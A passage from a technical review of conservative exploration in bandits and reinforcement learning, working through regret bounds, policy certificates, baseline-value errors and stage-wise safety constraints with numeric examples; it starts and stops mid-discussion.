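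The proof of Theorem 3 uses the rule in the text, so the misprint does not affect the theorem. The paper includes no experiments, and running the printed algorithm once on an ordinary bandit would probably have exposed the error.

### Bounds for four settings

The proof uses only C, so Yang and colleagues obtain a bound for each setting by choosing a base learner. The table omits constants and logarithms, and G stands for Δ₀/(αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀)).

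| Setting | Base learner | Lower bound on regret | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A arms | UCB | max{√(AT), A·G} | √(AT) + A·G |
| Linear bandit, d features | LinUCB | max{d√T, d²·G} | d√T + d²·G |
| Tabular Markov decision process | UCBVI-BF | max{√(H³SAT), H³SA·G} | √(H³SAT) + H³SA·G |
| Low-rank Markov decision process | LSVI-UCB | max{√(d²H³T), d²H³·G} | √(d³H⁴T) + d³H⁴·G |

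LinUCB is the linear UCB algorithm that CLUCB wraps. A tabular Markov decision process has few enough states and actions for the learner to keep separate statistics for each state-action pair. UCBVI-BF is a version of UCB-VI that uses narrower margins where the value of the next state varies little.

In the low-rank setting there can be infinitely many states, but each state-action pair has d known features. The expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features, so researchers also call this a linear Markov decision process. LSVI-UCB estimates an action's value by linear regression on the features and adds a margin for uncertainty.

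Yang and colleagues say their upper bounds for the first three settings tighten or match earlier results with much simpler analyses. For ordinary bandits, the bound on the added regret improves on the 2016 bound by the factor Δ₀/(αV₀ + Δ₀), though the algorithm is nearly the same. For linear bandits, the lower bound shows that the factor d² in CLUCB's bound was necessary, at least when baseline rounds reveal nothing about the other actions. For tabular problems, the new bound has H³SA where the earlier analysis of CUCB-VI had H⁵S²A.

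The upper and lower bounds match in every setting except the low-rank one. There, the ordinary regret bounds differ by a factor of √(dH), where d is the number of features and H the number of steps. The number of baseline episodes depends on the square of the regret constant, so its bounds differ by a factor of dH, which is 100 with ten features and ten steps. The low-rank lower bound is also less secure than the others, because the paper supports it only by extrapolating from linear bandits and tabular problems.

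This mismatch comes from LSVI-UCB, not the wrapper. For Budget-Exploration, a base learner with regret of order d√(H³n) would remove it, apart from logarithmic factors and any losses that matter only early in learning. The obvious candidate is the nearly optimal learner for linear Markov decision processes from He et al. (2023). For LCBCE, the learner would also need valid certificates with total slack of the same order, which a proof of low regret does not provide.

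### Certificates for the policy that runs

A certificate has to be a lower bound on the value of the policy that the wrapper is about to run. For Markov decision processes, Yang and colleagues calculate a different quantity in their appendix. They work backwards from the last step, subtract a margin from each action's estimated value, and take the action with the highest lower bound in each state. This gives a lower bound on what the best policy can earn, but the base learner runs the policy with the highest upper bounds, which may choose other actions.

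An episode with one state and one step is enough to show the problem:

| Action | True value | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

The base learner picks the second action because its upper bound is higher. The appendix's formula uses the larger of the two lower bounds and certifies the policy at 0.49, although the policy earns only 0.10. If the constraint requires 0.45 per episode, the wrapper calculates a surplus of at least 0.04, but the policy falls short by 0.35. The wrapper would run the policy even with no savings and break the constraint, although both confidence intervals are correct.

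The repair is to follow the deployed policy at every step, as Garcelon and colleagues had already done in CUCB-VI and CUCRL2, instead of taking the best lower bound. In the example, this gives a valid certificate of zero. Theorem 3 is unaffected because it assumes valid certificates, but the bounds for Markov decision processes need this repair when the gap is unknown.

The repair also makes the margins harder to choose. The base learner derives its policy from the same data that the certificate uses, so it may favour actions that did well by luck. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, point out that methods for evaluating a fixed policy give little or no guarantee in this situation. They start from a set of models (possible rewards and transition probabilities) that contains the true one with high probability. The policy's lowest value under any model in the set is a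 valid certificate, however the learner chose the policy.

Dann and colleagues require a learner to give, before each episode, an interval that contains the value of its next policy and a limit on how far this policy is from the best one. The interval may not be wider than the limit. They also bound the sum of these limits over all episodes, because otherwise a learner could always give the widest possible interval, which would be useless. LCBCE would remain safe with a learner whose certificates were always zero, but it would never explore more often than the very cautious learner in the first section.

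If the limits sum to at most C√n after n episodes, both conditions of Theorem 3 hold. The total regret is at most the sum of the limits. The total slack is too, because a certificate at the lower end of the interval differs from the true value by at most the interval's width. A learner can also set the limit to the distance between an upper bound on the best policy's value and the certificate. This distance bounds the sum of regret and slack, so the wrapper's constant is C instead of 2C.

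For tabular problems, Dann and colleagues give a learner whose certificates add up to order

√(H²SAn) + H³S²A

after n episodes, ignoring logarithms. Combining it with LCBCE would give a conservative algorithm with valid certificates. The first term is smaller than the one in the table because Dann and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The appendix of Yang and colleagues describes the tabular problem in the same way, but a lower bound with H³ cannot hold there, since it would contradict this result over a long enough horizon. It applies when the probabilities may change from step to step.

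The second term does not grow with n, so a summary of ordinary regret can often leave it out. For a conservative learner, it may outweigh the first term because the shortfall peaks early. In a problem with 12 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, where the baseline earns 5 per episode, the gap is 1 and α is 0.1, the first term alone allows a shortfall of 800, while the second could add as much as 576,000. Theorem 3 excludes such a term by requiring the regret to stay below C√n from the first round on. The table's bound for tabular reinforcement learning is therefore convincing for large n, but it may greatly understate the number of baseline episodes.

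For low-rank problems, the repaired certificate needs a further proof. The margin in LSVI-UCB is wide enough for value functions based on the best action in each state. A certificate for the deployed policy uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, and the original proof does not cover this combination.

### Old certificates and new data

LCBCE updates the certificates of all past policies whenever the base learner has new data. For a bandit, this takes little computation because all trials of an arm share one lower bound, and it roughly halves the slack compared with keeping the bound from the time of each trial. For a Markov decision process, each old policy needs its own calculation, which adds up to about 4.5 million evaluations over 3,000 exploratory episodes.

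The proof for Markov decision processes does not need these updates. Its estimate of the slack adds up the margins from when each policy ran, so it applies directly to the original certificates. Re-evaluating a policy may even increase the slack, because new estimates can occasionally be less favourable than old ones.

For problems with fixed episodes, the wrapper can avoid this difficulty by keeping the higher of the old and new certificates. If all certificates hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, the higher one is valid too, and the total slack never increases. The operator can then re-evaluate a policy as often as computing time allows, or not at all.

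### From regret to the number of episodes

An operator may care less about total regret than about how long it takes to find a good policy. A policy is ε-optimal if it earns at most ε less than the best one. If the problem stays the same throughout, a result on the time needed to find an ε-optimal policy follows from the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, though they do not give one.

After n exploratory rounds, the average regret per round is at most C√n/n = C/√n. This is at most ε once

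n ≥ C²/ε²

If the operator then picks one of the n exploratory policies at random, that policy's expected loss compared with the best policy is at most ε. In the running example with C = 4 and ε = 0.05, this takes 6,400 exploratory rounds.

The conservative learner needs the same exploratory rounds and also has to play the baseline. With a known gap there are 534 baseline rounds, which is about 8% extra. With certificates there are up to 2,133, or about 33% extra. For a known gap, the extra share is

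ε² / (4αV₀(αV₀ + Δ₀))

and for LCBCE it is four times this. The regret constant cancels out, so the percentages do not depend on how difficult the problem is to learn, provided that the regret bound holds from the start. They depend strongly on the precision that the operator wants. With ε = 0.01, the learner needs 160,000 exploratory rounds, and the baseline adds only 0.3% with a known gap or 1.3% with certificates.

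A policy picked at random is good only on average. Dann and colleagues note that a regret bound limits the total loss but doesn't show which episodes were good. A learner can use certificates to identify a good policy if it also has an upper bound on the best policy's value, as UCB-type learners do. A policy's value is then below the best policy's by at most the difference between that upper bound and the policy's certificate.

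Suppose these differences sum to at most 2C√n, with one C√n for the distance from the upper bound to the policy's true value and another for the slack. The smallest difference is then at most 2C/√n. To guarantee a policy with a difference of at most ε = 0.05, the learner in the running example needs 4C²/ε² = 25,600 exploratory rounds, four times as many as for a random choice. The 2,133 baseline rounds are again about 8% of that number.

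*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using such certificates to decide when to deploy a policy. The operator collects more data until the certified distance from the best policy falls below a chosen tolerance. This rule would be too strict for exploration, since a new policy starts with little evidence in its favour. LCBCE can run such a policy anyway if earlier savings cover the possible loss, and the operator can apply the stricter rule when choosing a policy to keep.

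## What the reduction assumes about the learner, the baseline and the environment

LCBCE assumes that the baseline's recorded value is correct, the certificates are valid and the environment doesn't change. Budget-Exploration needs a correct regret bound instead of valid certificates. If one of these assumptions is false, the wrapper may violate the conservative constraint or merely play the baseline more often than necessary. An error that is harmless under one wrapper can cause a violation under the other.

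### A regret bound for every round

Budget-Exploration needs a regret bound that holds after each round the base learner plays. Suppose the three 0.4 arms in the five-armed bandit give no reward instead, and the base learner is tuned for a million visitors. It tries each arm 1,000 times in rotation, then settles on the one with the best average. The trials add 1,900 to the regret, well within the 4,000 that C = 4 allows over a million rounds. But during the trials the learner averages only 0.22 a round, which is 0.23 less than the constraint requires. The 26.7 that Budget-Exploration has saved runs out after about 116 rounds, and by the end of the trials the total reward is more than 1,100 below the required level.

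A standard remedy is to restart the learner with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, tuning it to each one. If the tuned learner's regret is at most C√n for every horizon n, the restarted learner's regret stays below 3.42 · C√n after any number of rounds n. The required budget depends on the square of the constant multiplying √n, so the number of baseline rounds in the running example rises from 534 to about 6,200. A learner designed to work without a known horizon usually needs fewer baseline rounds.

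The bound must also hold with high probability. If a learner spends its first 1,000 rounds on an arm with zero reward in one run out of 100, its expected regret rises by only 6. But in that run it falls 450 short, and the wrapper has saved only 26.7 to cover the shortfall. If the operator has promised a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the constraint fails 100 times as often as promised.

Markov's inequality turns any bound on expected regret into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but it divides the constant by δ. For δ = 0.01, the number of baseline rounds becomes 10,000 times as large. If the constraint only has to hold on average across runs, a bound on expected regret is enough for Budget-Exploration, because it switches to the base learner at a fixed time. This argument does not cover the other wrappers, which switch at times that depend on the rewards.

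Yang and colleagues require a high-probability bound, but they take their figures for UCB and linear UCB from theorems in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* that bound the expected regret for a known horizon. The 2016 analysis by Wu and colleagues provides the required kind of bound for UCB. Its confidence intervals hold in all rounds at once, and its proof limits the regret after m exploratory rounds to about 2√(KLm), which is about 35√m for K = 4 and L = 76. With this bound, Budget-Exploration needs about 40,500 baseline rounds, still too many for a horizon of 10,000.

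CLUCB's guarantee holds in all rounds at once, because its ellipsoid is valid in all of them simultaneously. Kazerouni and colleagues describe the consequence of this result one round at a time, which may be why a reviewer for NIPS 2017, the conference that published the paper, worried that the guarantee might hold only for each round separately. In that case, with δ = 0.001 and 40,000 rounds, as in the paper's simulations, the chance of at least one failure could be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is almost 1.

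### Learners without a bound

Nobody has a useful regret bound for a typical deep network, so Budget-Exploration cannot calculate how much budget to save before running one. LCBCE also has only the trivial certificate of zero to add up.

The safe-playing strategy from 2016 can still wrap such a network, but without a regret bound there is no guarantee that the baseline rounds will ever stop. If the network never learns and always picks a 0.4 arm, it acts in half of all rounds, because each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget and each exploratory round uses 0.05. Total reward stays near 90% of the baseline's forever. This satisfies the constraint, but the company would have earned more by not changing its website. An operator can limit this loss by setting a date for ending the experiment.

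Certificates can also come from data instead of from a theory of the learner. Garcelon et al. and Yang et al. both left open how to make conservative versions of model-free algorithms, which learn values or policies directly, without estimating transition probabilities. Daoudi et al. take up the question with off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by other policies to estimate what a policy would earn.

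A common form of off-policy evaluation reweights the logged rewards. If the old policy showed a page to one visitor in ten and the new policy would show it to everyone, each logged reward from that page counts ten times. The weights multiply over an episode, so if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten logged actions, that episode gets a weight of 1,024. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate, and the certificate may be too low to be useful. The operator should also evaluate the network on data it did not train on.

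### Pausing when every visitor is different

Pausing the base learner does no harm in the five-armed bandit, because the arms are the same after the pause and the learner can make the same proposal again. In a contextual problem, each proposal is for one particular visitor, and the next visitor may need a different one.

The wrapper's test also affects which visitors the learner collects data on. Suppose the guaranteed budget is 0.20 and the constraint requires 0.45. For a regular visitor, the learner proposes a page with a certificate of 0.30, which uses at most 0.15 of the budget, so the wrapper accepts it. For a newcomer, the certificate is zero and the page might use 0.45, so the wrapper plays the baseline. The learner therefore collects more data on regulars and their certificates improve, while its estimates for newcomers remain uncertain.

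CLUCB's regret bound survives this selection. The width of its confidence interval for an action with features φ is proportional to w = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), where V is the matrix of past exploratory features. Kazerouni and colleagues use a lemma which states that, for any sequence of k feature vectors of length at most D,

sum of min(1, w²) over the sequence ≤ 2d · log(1 + kD²/(λd))

With four features, D = λ = 1 and 10,000 exploratory rounds, the right-hand side is about 63. The lemma makes no assumption about where the vectors come from, so it still holds if the wrapper has removed some visitors. The ellipsoid also remains valid, as long as the wrapper decides whether to remove a visitor before it sees the reward. If an engineer deleted rounds with low rewards from the data afterwards, the estimates would be too high.

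A guarantee for visitors who arrive as independent draws from one population may fail. Consider a learner that must choose a single page for everyone:

| Visitors | Share | Page A earns | Page B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 20% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Newcomers | 80% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.38 | 0.62 |

If the wrapper vetoes the newcomers, the learner gets data only from regulars and learns to choose page A. A certificate that treats these regulars as a random sample of all visitors might put page A's average at 0.65. Once the wrapper stops vetoing newcomers, page A earns 0.38 on average, so each round uses 0.07 of the budget while the wrapper records a gain of 0.20.

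The operator can avoid this selection problem by having the wrapper decide before it receives any information about the next visitor. Its decision then depends only on past data, so the visitors in the exploratory rounds are still independent draws from the whole population. But the wrapper needs a certificate for the learner's average reward over all visitors, and it can't withhold only the risky ones from the learner. Yang and colleagues avoid selection in a similar way, since every episode in their Markov decision processes starts in the same state and the wrapper chooses a policy before the episode begins.

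Selection can also occur within an episode. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an algorithm that explores with a UCB policy and overrides it with the baseline when necessary. If the override always came at the fourth of ten steps, the learner would see only the later states that the baseline leads to. The algorithm therefore includes a procedure to keep exploration unbiased across states.

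### Seasonal change

CLUCB allows the mix of visitors to change with the seasons, as long as the same weights describe their preferences. If the preferences themselves change, old certificates can become invalid. Suppose the best arm earns 0.6 in summer and 0.3 in winter, while the baseline earns 0.5 all year and the constraint requires 0.45 per round. After 5,000 summer trials, the arm has a certificate of 0.55. In winter, the wrapper counts a gain of 0.10 for each round on this arm, but the true budget falls by 0.15. After 200 rounds, a surplus of 30 is gone, but the wrapper would calculate it as 50 if the certificate stayed the same. The winter data barely correct this error, because 200 trials lower the arm's average only from 0.60 to 0.59.

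A pause can make this worse, because a learner that the wrapper stops in August and resumes in December continues as if no time had passed. Adding the season to the features, discarding old data or restarting the learner may help, but each leaves less data for each certificate, so the learner needs more baseline rounds. A test on received rewards detects the drop as it happens, and some base learners allow for rewards that change arbitrarily, though their regret bounds are larger.

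### Errors in the baseline value

Suppose the baseline actually earns 0.5 a round, but the company's records show 0.45. A promise of 90% of the baseline then requires only 0.405 a round, which is 81% of the true value. An arm with a certificate of 0.41 would appear to satisfy the promise, and LCBCE could let the learner play it indefinitely.

If the recorded baseline value is 0.55, the wrapper credits each baseline round with 0.05 more than it earned, but it also raises the requirement to 0.495, or 99% of the true value. Under LCBCE, the higher requirement always outweighs the false credit as long as rewards cannot be negative, so the true constraint still holds. The effect on Budget-Exploration is the opposite, because it calculates the length of its saving phase from the recorded value, and a higher value shortens that phase. The table uses C = 4, a best arm that earns 0.6, and a gap of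 0.1 as the input for Budget-Exploration.

| Recorded value | Requirement as a share of the true value | Baseline rounds, Budget-Exploration | Baseline rounds, LCBCE, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 81% | 613 | 1,823 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 534 | 2,133 |
| 0.55 | 99% | 469 | 2,771 |

With a recorded value of 0.55, Budget-Exploration saves about 23.5 in its 469 baseline rounds, less than the 26.7 that the base learner may need. With a recorded value of 0.45, it saves more than 26.7. A cautious operator should therefore enter a low estimate in Budget-Exploration and a high one in LCBCE.

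False credit is also dangerous when the required level comes from somewhere else, such as a loan contract that sets it at 0.45 a round. If the wrapper uses 0.55 for a baseline that actually earns 0.50, it counts a saving of 0.10 per baseline round instead of 0.05. After 900 baseline rounds its supposed surplus is 90, enough for 200 trials of an arm that pays nothing. After those trials the company has earned 450, but the contract requires 495.

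Historical data can make such errors small. If half of all visitors click, data from about 38,400 visitors is enough to estimate the baseline's value to within 0.005 with 95% confidence. A busy website collects that much data quickly, but a hospital may not. If there is too little data, the learner can estimate the baseline's mean while it runs, as in the 2016 algorithm.

For processes that never restart, the operator needs to know more than the baseline's long-run average reward. Garcelon and colleagues assume that the operator also knows the baseline's bias, which measures how much the starting state adds to or subtracts from the total reward. If both are unknown, CUCRL2 can use a high estimate of what the baseline would have earned and a low estimate of what the baseline did earn when it ran. Garcelon and colleagues call this approach very pessimistic and expect that better ones exist.

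Some algorithms need several more constants. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020), which studies a stricter constraint, counted seven bounds that the operator must know. The reviewer doubted that such assumptions hold in practice and asked what happens if the bounds are wrong. CLUCB also takes the noise level σ as an input. If the true noise is twice that level, a nominal 95% confidence interval for a single estimate contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

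### The zero point of the reward scale

The constraint limits losses to a fraction of the baseline's reward, so its strictness depends on where the company sets zero on the reward scale. Suppose Zonlex spends 0.45 per visitor on running its website, whichever page it shows. The baseline then earns 0.50 per visitor in revenue but only 0.05 in profit. A 10% loss of revenue is 0.05 per visitor, which is the entire profit, while a 10% loss of profit is only 0.005. The best arm earns 0.1 more than the baseline on either scale, and learning is no harder, but the number of baseline rounds changes considerably, as the table shows for Budget-Exploration with C = 4 and α = 0.1.

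| Amount added to every reward | Baseline's value | Permitted loss per round | Baseline rounds | Regret from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 107 | 11 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 534 | 53 |
| −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 7,619 | 762 |
| −0.495 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 79,602 | 7,960 |

The regret from these rounds grows without limit as V₀ approaches zero. At V₀ = 0, baseline rounds save nothing.

Changing the zero point can also make rewards negative, so an untried arm is no longer certain to earn at least zero. If Zonlex counts profit, a page that nobody clicks loses 0.45 per visitor. The constraint requires a profit of 0.045, so the first trial needs a surplus of 0.495. At 0.005 per baseline round, building up that surplus takes 99 rounds, compared with nine if the page were certain to earn at least zero.

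The formula doesn't work when the baseline's reward is negative. If a data centre spends 0.5 on each job, its reward is −0.5, and 90% of that is −0.45, so the baseline would violate the constraint in its first round. For costs, the operator should instead require the total to stay below (1 + α) times the baseline's total. The operator can also choose the permitted loss per round directly, in money or patients, and use it in place of αV₀ in the formulas. The choice of zero then no longer matters, except that the wrapper still needs a value for the lowest reward an untried arm could give.

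CLUCB's bound on the number of baseline rounds has a related problem, because it depends on r, the least that the baseline earns in any round. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 from almost every visitor but only 0.001 from a rare type. With α = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the rare type makes the bound about 750 times as large. CLUCB itself behaves almost the same, because it doesn't use r. The proof uses r only to show that the baseline's total reward grows fast enough, so a lower limit on the average reward would work just as well. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the stage-wise paper asked whether the baseline has to earn a positive reward at all. It does if the constraint permits only a fractional loss, because otherwise the constraint permits no loss.

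### What baseline rounds could teach

Yang and colleagues treat baseline rounds as uninformative. This can waste useful data when actions share features or states.

Kazerouni and colleagues explain that CLUCB leaves these rounds out of its estimates mainly to simplify the analysis, and that an operator who has the baseline's past data could use them. To see how useful the data are, consider a linear bandit with two features and unknown weights a and b. The baseline ad has features (1, 0), so it earns a. Two new ads have features (1, 1) and (1, 2), so they earn a + b and a + 2b.

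If the learner has tried only the first new ad, it can estimate a + b but not a and b separately, so it can't estimate the second new ad's reward well. Baseline data provide an estimate of a, which lets the learner work out b. With 10,000 baseline rounds, 400 trials of the first new ad and a noise level of 0.5, it can estimate the second new ad's reward with a standard error of about 0.05, without ever having shown that ad.

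Even without these data, the baseline's known reward gives an equation for the weights. A baseline that shows different ads to different visitors gives several equations. If its actions span all d dimensions and the operator knows exactly what each one earns, the equations determine every weight, and the learner has nothing left to explore. CLUCB does not use these equations either.

In reinforcement learning, CUCRL2 does update its estimates after baseline rounds. Garcelon and colleagues point out that UCRL2 can use transitions observed under any policy, and that this causes no major difficulty in the proof. In the two-visit treatment example from the section on 2016 to 2020, the certificate was 0.87 after subtracting a margin of 0.15 for the first visit. If the hospital's existing policy gives the same drug at that visit, data from enough patients bring this margin close to zero, and the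 certificate rises to about 1.02 before any patient has received the new treatment.

How much a learner gains depends on what the baseline tries. The same is true of safe batch learning, which improves a policy using only past data. Daoudi and colleagues note that it implicitly requires the baseline to explore enough. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* makes this an explicit condition for problems in which an action combines several parts. In its routing example, the baseline must use every road segment in at least one of its routes, but it never has to take the best route.

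A black-box wrapper can pass baseline data to the base learner only if the learner accepts observations of actions it did not choose. Learners that estimate a model or fit a regression usually do. For other learners, the operator would have to change the learner or its proof, which would make the reduction less convenient.

### From simulations to real problems

Simulations that follow the model's assumptions cannot show how a wrapper performs when those assumptions are violated. A NeurIPS reviewer made this criticism of the stage-wise paper's experiments. It also applies to the CLUCB experiments, in which Kazerouni and colleagues generated the rewards from a linear model with known noise.

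According to the NeurIPS meta-review, papers in this line of research usually mention recommendation systems and clinical trials but do not try to show how the constraint arises in a concrete problem. In a clinical trial, for instance, the number of treatments is probably small, and finding the best safe treatment quickly may matter more than low regret.

Logged data could provide a more realistic test, but a log of the baseline alone contains no rewards for pages the baseline never showed. The data would need to include a period in which the site chose pages at random and recorded the probability of each choice. They would also need to cover enough time for visitors' preferences to change.

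## When every round or episode must be safe

The conservative constraint applies only to the running total. After 10,000 rounds on the best arm of the five-armed bandit, a learner has earned 6,000, and the constraint required 4,500. It could then play an arm that gives no reward for 3,333 rounds in a row without breaking the constraint. Zonlex might accept this, since earlier earnings can cover later losses, but a hospital can't make up for treating 3,333 patients badly with good results for earlier patients.

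A stage-wise or episode-wise constraint rules this out, but then the learner can't use saved reward to explore. A learner that must choose a single arm each round can't move to an untried arm, because it can't raise that arm's certificate above zero without trying it. It needs to be able to try something new with a small probability or make a small change to what the baseline does.

### Exploring with a small probability

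Suppose the learner tosses a biased coin in every round. With probability ρ it plays a new arm with certificate c, and otherwise it plays the baseline. In the five-armed bandit, the expected reward of the round is then at least (1 − ρ) · 0.5 + ρc, which reaches the required 0.45 if

ρ ≤ 0.05 / (0.5 − c)

For an untried arm, the certificate c is zero and ρ can be 10%. When c is 0.26, ρ can be 21%, and when c is 0.45 or more, the learner can play the arm without randomizing.

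A learner that gains 0.05 of slack in each baseline round and uses 0.45 − c on each trial explores exactly as often as one under a per-round rule. The advantage of the cumulative constraint is the credit for past trials, which does not help under a per-round rule. After 100 trials of the arm with a certificate of 0.26, this credit allows about 137 more.

The coin satisfies the rule only on average. A visitor it assigns to the new arm gets whatever reward that arm gives. This may be acceptable for a web page, but it gives an individual patient no more protection than an ordinary A/B test.

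### Small steps from the baseline action

Some actions can be changed by small amounts, as when a doctor raises a dose by 3%. If the reward is linear in the action's features, a small change has only a small effect on the expected reward, so the learner can keep every round safe. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh build on this in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, taking both the rule and the idea of random changes to the baseline action from Khezeli and Bitar (2019).

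In a cautious round, the learner plays

(1 − ρ) · (baseline action) + ρζ

where ζ is a random vector. If ζ has length 1 and the unknown weights have length at most S, ζ can earn no less than −S. A baseline action that earns r then leaves at least (1 − ρ)r − ρS, which meets the requirement if ρ is at most αr/(r + S). For r = 0.5, S = 1 and α = 0.1, ρ is 1/30. The expected reward is at least 0.45 in whichever direction ζ points, so no patient has to rely on a lucky draw.

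Each round of the algorithm, in outline, goes as follows:

1. The learner estimates the weights and draws an ellipsoid around the estimate, as in CLUCB, but it uses the data from all rounds.
2. It finds the safe set, which contains every action with a certificate of at least (1 − α)r.
3. If the safe set is not empty and there is enough data in every direction, it plays the most promising action in that set.
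4. Otherwise, it plays the baseline action with a random change.

"Enough data" has a precise meaning. The matrix V adds up the data so far, and its smallest eigenvalue shows how much the learner knows about the direction it has explored least. This eigenvalue has to reach

(2Lβ / (Δ + αr))²

where L is the greatest length of an action, β the radius of the ellipsoid and Δ a lower limit on the baseline gap. The best action earns at least r + Δ, and its certificate is at most 2Lβ divided by the square root of the eigenvalue below its true reward. Once the eigenvalue reaches the threshold, the certificate is at least (1 − α)r, so the safe set contains the best action. From then on, the usual analysis of the base learner applies. Without this condition, the learner might settle for the best action in a safe set that is still too small.

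One version of the algorithm, SCLUCB, chooses the action with the highest upper bound. Its regret after T rounds is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same order as without the constraint. The other version, SCLTS, uses Thompson sampling, which draws random weights from around the estimate and plays the best action for them. SCLTS is easier to compute, but its regret bound is larger by the square root of a logarithm. Moradipari and colleagues show that SCLTS plays cautious actions only on the order of log T times, whereas the bound for Khezeli and Bitar's earlier algorithm was of order √T.

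The logarithm is multiplied by a large factor. With four features, L = 1, a gap of 0.1 and β = 5, the threshold is about 4,400. If the baseline action is always the same, a cautious round adds only ρ²/4, or 1/3,600, to the smallest eigenvalue on average. The learner therefore needs about 16 million cautious rounds before it may first choose freely. Similarly large figures in the bounds for CLUCB came from loose proofs, and the algorithm did much better in simulations. Here the threshold is part of the algorithm, so an operator who follows it as written has to wait that long.

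In general, dividing the threshold by the information gained per cautious round gives a number of order

d² / ((αr)² (αr + Δ)²)

ignoring logarithms. For CLUCB, the corresponding bound is d²/(αr(αr + Δ)). The stricter rule squares the part that depends on α, which adds a factor of 133 in this example.

### Several learners and several tasks

Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, extend SCLUCB to a network of N agents. All agents play the same action, but each sees a reward that depends on its own unknown weights. They aim to find the action with the highest average reward across the network. After choosing a new action, the agents repeat it for several rounds while exchanging numbers with their neighbours, until each has a good estimate of the average reward. Averaging reduces the noise, so collaboration improves the regret by a factor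 of √N. Communication adds a factor that is logarithmic for well-connected networks, and the safety rule adds only lower-order terms.

The rule in this setting applies only to the network's average reward. If the baseline gives each of two agents 0.5, an action that gives one agent 0.9 and the other nothing still satisfies the rule, because the average is 0.45. The safety check uses the baseline's reward in the round when the agents choose the action, so if that reward rises while they are still repeating the action, it may no longer satisfy the rule. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the search for the most promising safe action as a convex problem, but maximising a convex function is generally hard, which is one reason Moradipari and colleagues preferred Thompson sampling.

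In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, Lin and Moothedath consider many related tasks, such as recommending films to different users. Each task has its own vector of d weights, but every vector is a combination of the same r patterns, with r much smaller than d. Learning these patterns jointly requires less data than learning each task separately.

Safe-AltGDmin plays slightly changed baseline actions for the first √N of N rounds. It then fits the patterns and the weights by alternating between gradient descent and least squares, and from then on plays whichever action looks best, refitting a few times. For 10,000 rounds, the first phase lasts 100 rounds, and the later refits come after rounds 1,000 and 3,162. The later phases do not use a safe set. The argument for their safety is that the best action beats the requirement by Δ + αr, so if the estimates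 are accurate enough, the action that looks best also meets the requirement.

This removes the long wait, but the proof assumes that the feature vectors of the chosen actions are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner picks actions using earlier data. The theorem even allows ρ = 0, which means playing the unchanged baseline. A fixed baseline action would reveal nothing about the other directions, but under the assumption the feature vectors vary in every direction.

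The claimed regret also needs a correction, because the bound grows at least linearly with the number of tasks T. It is proportional to σ√(rNT), where σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of all weights. Lin and Moothedath treat σ as a constant and conclude that regret grows more slowly than T. But they also assume that the length of every task's weight vector is at least some fixed constant, which forces σ to grow at least like √(T/r). The bound is then of order T√N. Separate learning has regret of order dT√N, so sharing data would remove the factor d but would not improve the dependence on T.

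The synthetic experiments used 100 tasks with 100 features, two shared patterns and ten actions each, and the fifth-best action was the baseline. Lin and Moothedath report that the algorithm satisfied the constraint throughout and beat its competitors, both in these experiments and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The synthetic rewards had a noise variance of only one millionth, so a learner could learn an action's reward almost exactly from a single trial. A slightly changed baseline action is also generally not one of the ten available actions. This limits the whole approach, because a site that recommends films can't show a visitor a blend of two films.

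### Mixing two policies one step at a time

Policies are easier to mix than films, because a policy can choose between actions at random. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, requires that, with high probability, the policies in all episodes simultaneously have values of at least γ. The baseline's value exceeds γ by a margin κ, which corresponds to αV₀.

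Their algorithm, StepMix, first computes an optimistic policy in the manner of UCB-VI. It then forms a series of candidates that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. Suppose a treatment takes three visits, the threshold γ is 2.0, and the data give these certificates:

| Visits that follow the baseline | Visits that follow the optimistic policy | Certificate |
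|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | none | 2.3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 1.8 |
| none | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.0 |

StepMix takes the passing candidate that departs furthest from the baseline, which has a certificate of 2.2, and mixes it with the next candidate, which has a certificate of 1.8. The two differ only at the second visit. The patient gets the usual drug at the first visit, either drug at the second, chosen by a fair coin toss, and the new drug at the third. This mixture has a certificate of exactly 2.0. As the estimates improve, exploration moves from the last visit towards the first. If no candidate passes, not even the baseline, StepMix runs the baseline, which is safe by assumption.

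A simpler algorithm, EpsMix, tosses one coin before the episode and runs either the optimistic policy or the baseline throughout. In the example, it could choose the optimistic policy 23% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that the chosen policy may fall below the threshold, and that the guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss. The same is true of StepMix to a lesser degree. If StepMix's coin selects the new drug, the patient's certificate drops to 1.8, compared with 1.0 under EpsMix.

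With high probability, the regret of StepMix over K episodes is at most of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀ (1/κ² + S/κ)

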